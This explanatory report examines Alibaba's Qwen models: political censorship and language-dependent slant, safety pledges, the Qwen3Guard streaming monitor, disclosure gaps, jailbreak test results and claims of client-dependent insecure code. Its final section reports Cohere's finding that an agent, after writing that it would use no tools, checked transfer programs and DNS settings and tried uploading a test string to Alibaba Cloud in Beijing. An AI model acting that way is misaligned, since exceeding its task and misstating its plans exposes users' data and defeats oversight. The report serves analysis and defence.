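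Some newer rules cover more than content. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued measures that require companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The measures do not set a level of danger at which a project must stop. The government has also paid more attention to severe risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0, from 2025, mentioned "catastrophic risks" without defining them. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, but it is guidance, and Alibaba can legally choose not to follow it.

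That could change if a Chinese developer builds a model with strong hacking abilities. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts a Reuters report of 7 July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits could restrict Alibaba's open releases far more than any current rule does, but none had stopped the company from releasing Qwen3.8-Max's weights a month after the report.

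### How the content rules affect Qwen's answers

The rules can shape an answer at three points. Filtering the training data limits what the model learns about a subject. Fine-tuning teaches it to refuse certain questions or prefer certain wording. Software around the hosted service can block a question or cut off an answer. The effects of filtering and fine-tuning are built into the weights that people download, but the blocking software applies only to the hosted service.

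Outsiders don't have the training data or Alibaba's keyword list, so they have to infer the cause from the answers. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a larger model from the Qwen3 series. They asked each model every question three times and looked for open refusals or official language, and for what they call "soft propaganda", answers that played down criticism and stressed the positive.

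Qwen2.5 at first seemed almost free of political control. It would discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, though it followed the official line on human rights in Tibet and freedom of religion. Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. When asked in English, it defended the government's conduct in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, but in Thai and Hindi it cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

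This is good evidence that slanted answers exist and vary by language, but a small qualitative study can't show how common they are. The two Qwen models differ in size as well as age, so comparing them doesn't by itself show that Alibaba tightened its controls between generations.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries with questions about many political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. The study counted refusals separately from answers that left out or played down important facts. Qwen, DeepSeek and the French model Mistral refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Qwen was also among the models that most often refused in their own generated text, rather than through an error or a pre-written message from the service.

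Not all of those refusals are censorship. The researchers noticed that their method sometimes counted a mere statement of ignorance about the person as a refusal. Ignorance might explain part of the Arabic result, since a model trained on less text in a language probably has less information about politicians when answering in it. A raw refusal rate therefore tends to overstate political control, and it does not measure slanted answers.

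*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) examines whether models refuse political prompts because of the politics or to avoid harm, using Qwen 2.5 32B as one of its examples. The researchers take political prompts that models tend to refuse, remove the political content and ask again. If the models then refuse less often, the politics probably triggered the refusals, because a model that was only avoiding harm should still refuse a harmful request. The method works less well when removing the politics also removes the harm, as it might with a question about organising a violent protest.

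Measuring the hosted layer requires a different design. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a 2025 audit of Qwen's competitor DeepSeek, sent 646 politically sensitive prompts to the company's API. Twelve (1.9%) triggered a block outside the model. The service rejected four with an error message and returned an empty reply to the other eight. The audit also found many cases in which the model reasoned about sensitive material and then left it out of the final answer. These figures don't apply to Qwen, but the audit shows that an API test can miss most of the political control if it looks only for blocked requests.

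Alibaba's service in China also has such blocks. Colville and colleagues report that Qwen, like the chatbots from ByteDance and Baidu, no longer answers questions there about developing situations such as protests. But a hosted service can be less restricted than the downloaded weights. When Colville's team tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the downloaded model kept closer to official narratives than the version on Kimi's international website, which could search the web and cite foreign sources. On the most sensitive questions, the website began an answer from such sources and then replaced it with a refusal.

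The controls in the weights also affect products with no obvious link to China. Abeja, a Japanese company with government grants, built a model on Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model listed the allegations alongside Beijing's denials. One answer identified the model as a product of Alibaba Cloud and included the sentence "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes a similar case in Uganda, where a local-language chatbot built on Qwen3 repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of the Ugandan government.

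Developers can try to train this out, but removing refusals is not enough. Colville and colleagues point to "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek that no longer refused political questions but still gave guided answers. A company that builds on Qwen would have to check the content of the answers in each language its customers use.

### The safety commitments of December 2024

The AIIA commitments deal with a wider idea of safety. Alibaba was one of 17 companies that signed them in December 2024, along with its affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. According to the text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the signatories promise to:

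- set up a safety team with a designated leader, define "realistic" risk baselines and take appropriate precautions with open-source releases;
- have specialists red-team models before releasing or updating them;
- protect training data from tampering and users' data from leaks;
- monitor their infrastructure and test it for security weaknesses;
- tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it poses;
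- study the risks of newer applications, such as agents and robots, and share the findings.

The main foreign counterpart is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The two texts share some language. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese version has more detail on data and infrastructure, and includes the line on open source. The Seoul signatories went further on severe risks, agreeing to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, to say what they would do if a model reached one, and to publish these commitments in a safety framework.

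Alibaba did not sign the safety commitments at the Seoul summit. The organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, but only Zhipu signed there. 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. Alibaba also does not appear to have published its own frontier safety framework. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published China's first comprehensive framework in July 2025. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, helped write that framework. The commitments that Alibaba did sign let it choose its own risk baseline and do not require it to say what would happen if a model crossed that baseline.

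Follow-up on the commitments has been limited. In March 2025, CAICT, which leads the work on them, began collecting examples of how companies were carrying them out. That July it helped launch a revised version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The new version added a promise of international cooperation and asked companies to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings, but dropped the specific mention of agents and robots. CAICT also said it would use disclosure and testing to put the commitments into practice. By then there were 22 signatories and a website with 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the practices generic, with little detail about what any single company did.

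Observers disagree about what the promises are worth. Singer argues that state backing gives them more weight than a purely private pledge, because CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Earlier proposals by working groups of the same alliance, in 2019 and 2020, became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Colville and colleagues are more sceptical, noting that the CAC was drawing up its own test standards at the time, so companies were promising an international audience a kind of red-teaming that they already needed for approval in China.

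The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for political stability as well as technical reliability. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) therefore warns against reading the pledge as proof that Chinese companies and Western safety researchers fear the same things.

The sceptics' case is stronger on red-teaming, where the pledge overlaps with the filing rules, than on open-source releases and public disclosure, which the content tests barely cover. But the promises in those two areas are also the vaguest, and the lack of misuse tests in Qwen3.8-Max's model card suggests that they have had limited effect. The omission may not break a promise to take "appropriate" precautions, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to tell the public about a model's risks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) similarly concluded that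 China's leading labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority.

### Alibaba's own rules and the Uyghur detection case

Alibaba's own policy is the easiest of the three to change, since the company writes it. Alibaba's *Model Governance* lists six principles for AI development: people-centricity, inclusion and integrity, privacy protection, safety and reliability, trustworthiness and controllability, and open co-governance. They are too broad for anyone to check whether a particular decision follows them. The list of prohibited uses is more concrete. Customers may not use Qwen to exploit children, promote violence or terrorism, commit fraud, spread disinformation or assist human trafficking. They may not use it to infer people's emotions at work or in schools unless the law allows it. A qualified professional must review its output before anyone relies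 on it for a high-risk medical, legal or financial decision.

Alibaba enforces these rules with automated checks, human reviewers and user reports, and it can suspend an account. It has much less power over people who run the weights themselves, because the Apache 2.0 licence does not restrict what they use a model for.

The policy also bans surveillance and biometric identification, such as facial recognition, without explicit consent. This rule deserves attention because in December 2020, before Qwen existed, the surveillance research firm IPVM and the *New York Times* reported that Alibaba Cloud's website had described software that could detect whether a face in a picture or video was Uyghur. The feature was part of Cloud Shield, a content-moderation service. A website using it could, for example, have flagged a video for review because the person in it appeared to be Uyghur. The reference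 to Uyghurs disappeared from Alibaba Cloud's website around the time the reports came out.

Alibaba replied that it was "dismayed" to learn that its cloud unit had developed the technology. It said the technology was a trial that had never left a testing environment, and that no customer had deployed it. It promised not to let anyone use its technology to target ethnic groups, and said it had removed ethnic tags from its products. Alibaba had documented the feature on its own website, but the claim that no customer used it rests on the company's word.

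The present policy would probably forbid a customer from using Qwen in this way. Its bans on discrimination and on surveillance without consent fit the case better than its ban on biometric identification, because identification usually means working out who a person is, and the 2020 software sorted faces by ethnicity without needing a name. However, Alibaba tells customers to avoid using its services for law enforcement, predictive policing or surveillance "unless explicitly permitted", without saying who gives the permission. In China that could be the state. And the policy governs customers' use of Qwen, whereas Alibaba's own engineers built the 2020 feature.

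## Safety work in the models and what outsiders have found

Alibaba can reduce harm through a model's training or through separate guard models that check prompts and answers. It has described its guard models in some detail but said much less about how it tests its largest models.

### How Qwen3Guard checks text

Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models, in September 2025. The models have 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained them on 1.19 million labelled examples, according to Instant Consumer Technology Team's *Inside Qwen's Midnight Release*. Even the largest is far smaller than a Max model, so running one adds little to the cost of an answer.

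Most earlier guard models sorted text into safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, controversial, for text whose harmfulness depends on the setting or on whose standards apply. With the same guard model, a children's app might block all controversial text while a research tool might allow it. Qwen3Guard also classifies the type of harm, such as violence, self-harm, the disclosure of personal information or politically sensitive content.

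To find borderline examples for training, Alibaba's researchers built two classifiers, one too strict and one too lenient, by varying the balance of safe and unsafe text in the classifiers' training data. They labelled an example controversial if the strict classifier classified it as unsafe and the lenient one classified it as safe. The label therefore marks where two models differ, which may not match where people would disagree.

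There are two versions of the guard model. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete prompt or answer and then writes its verdict. That is awkward for a chatbot, which displays its answer as it writes, because the user may have read the harmful part before the check begins. Qwen3Guard-Stream works during the writing:

1. It classifies the user's prompt, and the service can refuse at this point.
2. The main model writes a token, and the guard model reads it.
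3. Small classifiers attached to the guard's last layer label the answer so far. The guard keeps its internal record of the earlier text, so it doesn't have to start again.
4. If the label turns unsafe, the service can stop the answer. Otherwise the main model writes the next token.

In the third step, a checker that reread the whole answer after every token would process 500,500 tokens to monitor a 1,000-token answer, while the streaming version processes each token once.

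The drawback is that the guard has to classify unfinished text. An answer that starts by naming the ingredients of a poison might go on to give instructions, or to warn a parent which cleaning products not to mix. Stopping answers earlier shows users less harmful text but interrupts more harmless answers, and Qwen3Guard lets the operator choose when to stop. The release doesn't disclose which filters Alibaba runs on its own services or how strict they are.

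### The safety measures in Qwen4-Max

Alibaba gave safety more attention than usual when it launched Qwen4-Max. Stan reported that the company removed training data meant to improve the model's attack skills but kept material on defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. Alibaba also added training to reduce CBRN risks. According to Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026), this involved special datasets and adjustments after the main training.

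Removing data is meant to leave the model without some knowledge, while safety training mostly changes how it uses the knowledge it has. Removing data should be harder for a user to undo, but it can't cleanly separate attack from defence. An attacker also has to find a flaw before breaking into a system, and Alibaba deliberately kept the material that teaches how to find flaws.

Radar Digital also reports two test results that Alibaba gave to Reuters. Qwen4-Max scored 14.7% on a test of writing secure code, up from 8% for its predecessor. Alibaba also said it found no evidence in internal evaluations that the model could significantly increase users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks. Reuters did not independently verify either result.

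The secure-code score measures whether the programs the model writes for ordinary customers have security holes, so it concerns accidental flaws more than misuse. The score nearly doubled, but if it is the share of tasks completed securely, Qwen4-Max still failed about 85% of them. The model could be poor at writing secure code, or the test could be very hard. Other companies' scores on the same test would help show which, but Radar Digital gives none and does not name the test.

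The finding about dangerous tasks matters more and is harder to assess. A strong study would give one group the model and another only a search engine, set both the same task, and compare how far they got. A weak one would put a few dozen questions to the model and have staff read the answers. Either could find "no evidence" of a significant increase, and Alibaba doesn't say in its summary which kind it ran or what increase it would have counted as significant.

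It also matters whether the testers left the model's refusals in place. A test with refusals on is a reasonable guide to what most customers can get from a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, but a poor guide for an open-weight model, because people who download one can remove its refusals. Alibaba's finding about Qwen4-Max therefore doesn't automatically apply to the smaller Qwen4 models it is releasing openly. They are less capable, which lowers the risk, but users have more control over them.

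### How much Alibaba publishes

Alibaba has published a bad result, its secure-code score. Many other test results in China remain unpublished, because the filing process for public chatbots requires companies to test their models' answers but doesn't require them to publish the results. Some outside testing doesn't depend on what Alibaba chooses to publish. In July 2025, CAICT, the state institute that runs the AIIA commitments, rated 15 models, nine of them from the Qwen family.

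For its October 2026 report *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety-evaluation results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 31 had such a result by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. For the other 13, the developer had disclosed something about safety but no result that matched the particular model.

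Alibaba had results for 7 of its 238 releases (2.9%), a lower share than the start-ups in the study but a higher one than the other large companies. The five start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun) had results for 20 of 317 releases (6.3%). By subtraction, the other three large companies (Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent) had them for 4 of 302 (1.3%).

These percentages are imprecise. SemiAnalysis warns that developers count variants differently, and Alibaba often releases one generation in many sizes and versions. A company that publishes test results for only the largest model in a family of eight may get credit for one release in eight, while a start-up that releases a single model gets full credit for the same work. Alibaba would have needed only eight more results to match the start-ups' rate. But seven results in more than five years is very few, however the releases are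 counted.

Qwen4-Max came out two months after the count ended. Its secure-code score would probably qualify as a result if SemiAnalysis treats secure coding as a safety matter, because Alibaba disclosed it at launch for a named model. The statement about dangerous tasks probably would not qualify, because it gives a conclusion without a test or a score. The removal of attack data is a training decision, not an evaluation. The launch could therefore count as an improvement in disclosure, even though the claim most relevant to severe risk remains unsupported.

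Alibaba also scores low on two broader indices. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes one of them, the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on risk assessment, harms from current models, safety frameworks, plans for controlling AI that surpasses people, governance and information sharing. Alibaba Cloud received a D−, the lowest overall grade. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest, a C+.

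The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers only on what they disclose. Its 100 points cover subjects such as training data, computing power, risk tests and how people use the model. In December 2025 Alibaba scored 26, while the 13 companies in the index averaged about 41 and IBM scored 95. Publishing weights earns few of these points, so a developer with hundreds of open models can still score poorly.

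A low score on the Stanford index reflects a lack of disclosure, which is what the index is designed to measure. A company that did excellent safety work in private would get the same marks as one that did none. The AI Safety Index measures both disclosure and practice. On risk assessment, its graders can give little credit for tests they can't see, so Alibaba's practice may be better than its grade. But outsiders can only hold a company to a safety framework that it has published. Alibaba doesn't appear to have one, so a low mark in that area reflects a missing practice. The grades also depend on the panel's view of what a responsible company should do, particularly about AI that doesn't exist yet.

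### Direct tests of Qwen models

Tests of the models themselves do not depend on what Alibaba discloses. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) ran the same evaluations on six systems, including two image generators and one Qwen model, Qwen3-VL, which handles both text and images. The evaluations combined standard safety benchmarks, which mostly ask for harmful things openly, with adversarial tests, which disguise the request or word it to get around the model's training. The researchers also tested the models in several languages and against regulatory requirements.

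All the models did well on the standard benchmarks and badly under attack. In the worst cases, fewer than 6% of their responses were safe. GPT-5.2 had the strongest and most even results, while the other models each had weak areas.

The 6% describes what happens when someone tries hard to break Qwen3-VL using the methods that work best, not how often it misbehaves with ordinary users. Every model in the study had this weakness, so it isn't peculiar to Alibaba. The result is most useful as a warning about the other figures in this area. A developer could publish a high score on a standard benchmark, satisfy SemiAnalysis's definition and still have a model that a determined user can break. Qwen3-VL dates from 2025, so the study can't show whether the safety training in Qwen4-Max has helped.

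Hirundo, a company that sells tools for altering models after training, reported on 21 October 2026 that the security of code written by Qwen3-Coder changed with the client named in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. If that is right, two customers could ask for the same program and one could get a less secure version with no warning in the answer. Ordinary tests of code security would miss the difference because they don't name a client.

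There is a precedent in DeepSeek-R1. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases normally and 27% when the prompt described an industrial customer in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had designed this. It suggested that political training had given the model negative associations with certain words, which affected its coding, much as training on insecure code affected unrelated answers in the emergent misalignment experiments.

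That makes Hirundo's claim plausible but doesn't confirm it. Hirundo has released its own modified version of the model, so it benefits if developers believe the original has a problem. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication by 1 November and no response from the Qwen team. Anyone with the weights could repeat the measurement, so this question should be easier to settle than most questions about Alibaba's internal tests.

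### The upload attempt in Cohere's sandbox

The incident that drew the most attention involved Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in August 2026 as a preview of the Qwen4 design. People had downloaded it more than three million times by late October (Cornelißen, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, 2026). On 26 October, Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which describes what the model did in a sandbox, a test environment with no outside connection.

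Cohere was running CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents the work of a security analyst. The task was defensive. The model had to write a rule to detect malicious software that an attacker downloads into a temporary folder and then runs. Its written reasoning said that it would not use any tools. It then issued a series of commands, which Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, sets out:

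1. It listed the files in the temporary folder.
2. It checked which file-transfer programs the machine had.
3. It read the settings that the machine uses to look up internet addresses.
4. It tried to upload a short test string to a storage area on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked.

The sandbox blocked the upload, so no data got out. Cohere wrote that on a developer's laptop with normal access, the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed". When Cohere ran the same prompt again from a clean start, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

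Cohere put the rate at fewer than one call in 100,000. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million similar agent steps a week could see up to 100 attempts. Such rare behaviour is hard to catch before release. If it occurred once in 100,000 calls, a tester would need about 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Cohere then tried to find the trigger by giving the model the beginning of its own command and having it complete the rest hundreds of times. Between 23 and 36% of the completions contained an internal address from which servers on the main cloud platforms fetch temporary access keys. Cohere reads this as an attempt to steal credentials. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common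 watchlist address was an Alibaba file-transfer service.

Those percentages aren't directly comparable with the one in 100,000 figure, because they measure how the model finishes a transfer command that someone else has started. A command that saves a download needs a web address, and the address for access keys appears in a great deal of ordinary cloud documentation and security teaching material. A model trained on a lot of both could produce that address without any aim of stealing keys. On a real server, the command might still expose them.

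Cohere says it can't tell whether the upload was deliberate or left over from training. The case for deliberate design rests on the destination and on the mismatch between what the model wrote and what it did. A rare trigger would also help someone avoid detection, and sending a test string is a sensible way to check a connection before sending something valuable.

Most of the details fit an accident better than espionage. The model sent a placeholder, not the contents of a valuable file. It used plain commands that any log would record, and the same prompt did not trigger the behavior again. Alibaba probably trains its agents on its own cloud, where saving output to a storage area in Beijing would be routine, and a model could learn to repeat that step in the wrong place. A storage area on Alibaba Cloud need not even belong to Alibaba, since any customer can rent one. The mismatch between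 the model's written reasoning and its actions is weaker evidence than it seems, because such mismatches are common in models. Researchers whom TechCrunch consulted also thought a training quirk was more likely than espionage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026).

An accident is therefore the better explanation, though the evidence doesn't rule out design. Alibaba could help settle the question by saying who controls the storage area and whether its address appears in the training data. Outsiders could give the same half-written commands to models from other companies. If American models completed them with Amazon storage addresses as often as Qwen did with Alibaba's, the Beijing location would look much less suspicious.

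Cohere is also a competitor. It sells models that companies and governments run on their own machines, as many of them do with Qwen, and Cohere argues in its post that self-hosting a model doesn't make it safe. This is a reason to be careful with Cohere's framing, but there is less reason to doubt the commands it recorded, since others can download the same model and try to reproduce them.

AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment. Cornelißen notes that Alibaba had not answered requests from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October.

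Companies that run Qwen agents can protect themselves without knowing the cause by blocking outgoing connections except to addresses they have approved, and by keeping access keys off the machines where agents run. A guard model such as Qwen3Guard would be a weaker defence here because it checks prompts and answers for harmful content, and a short command that uploads a test string contains none.
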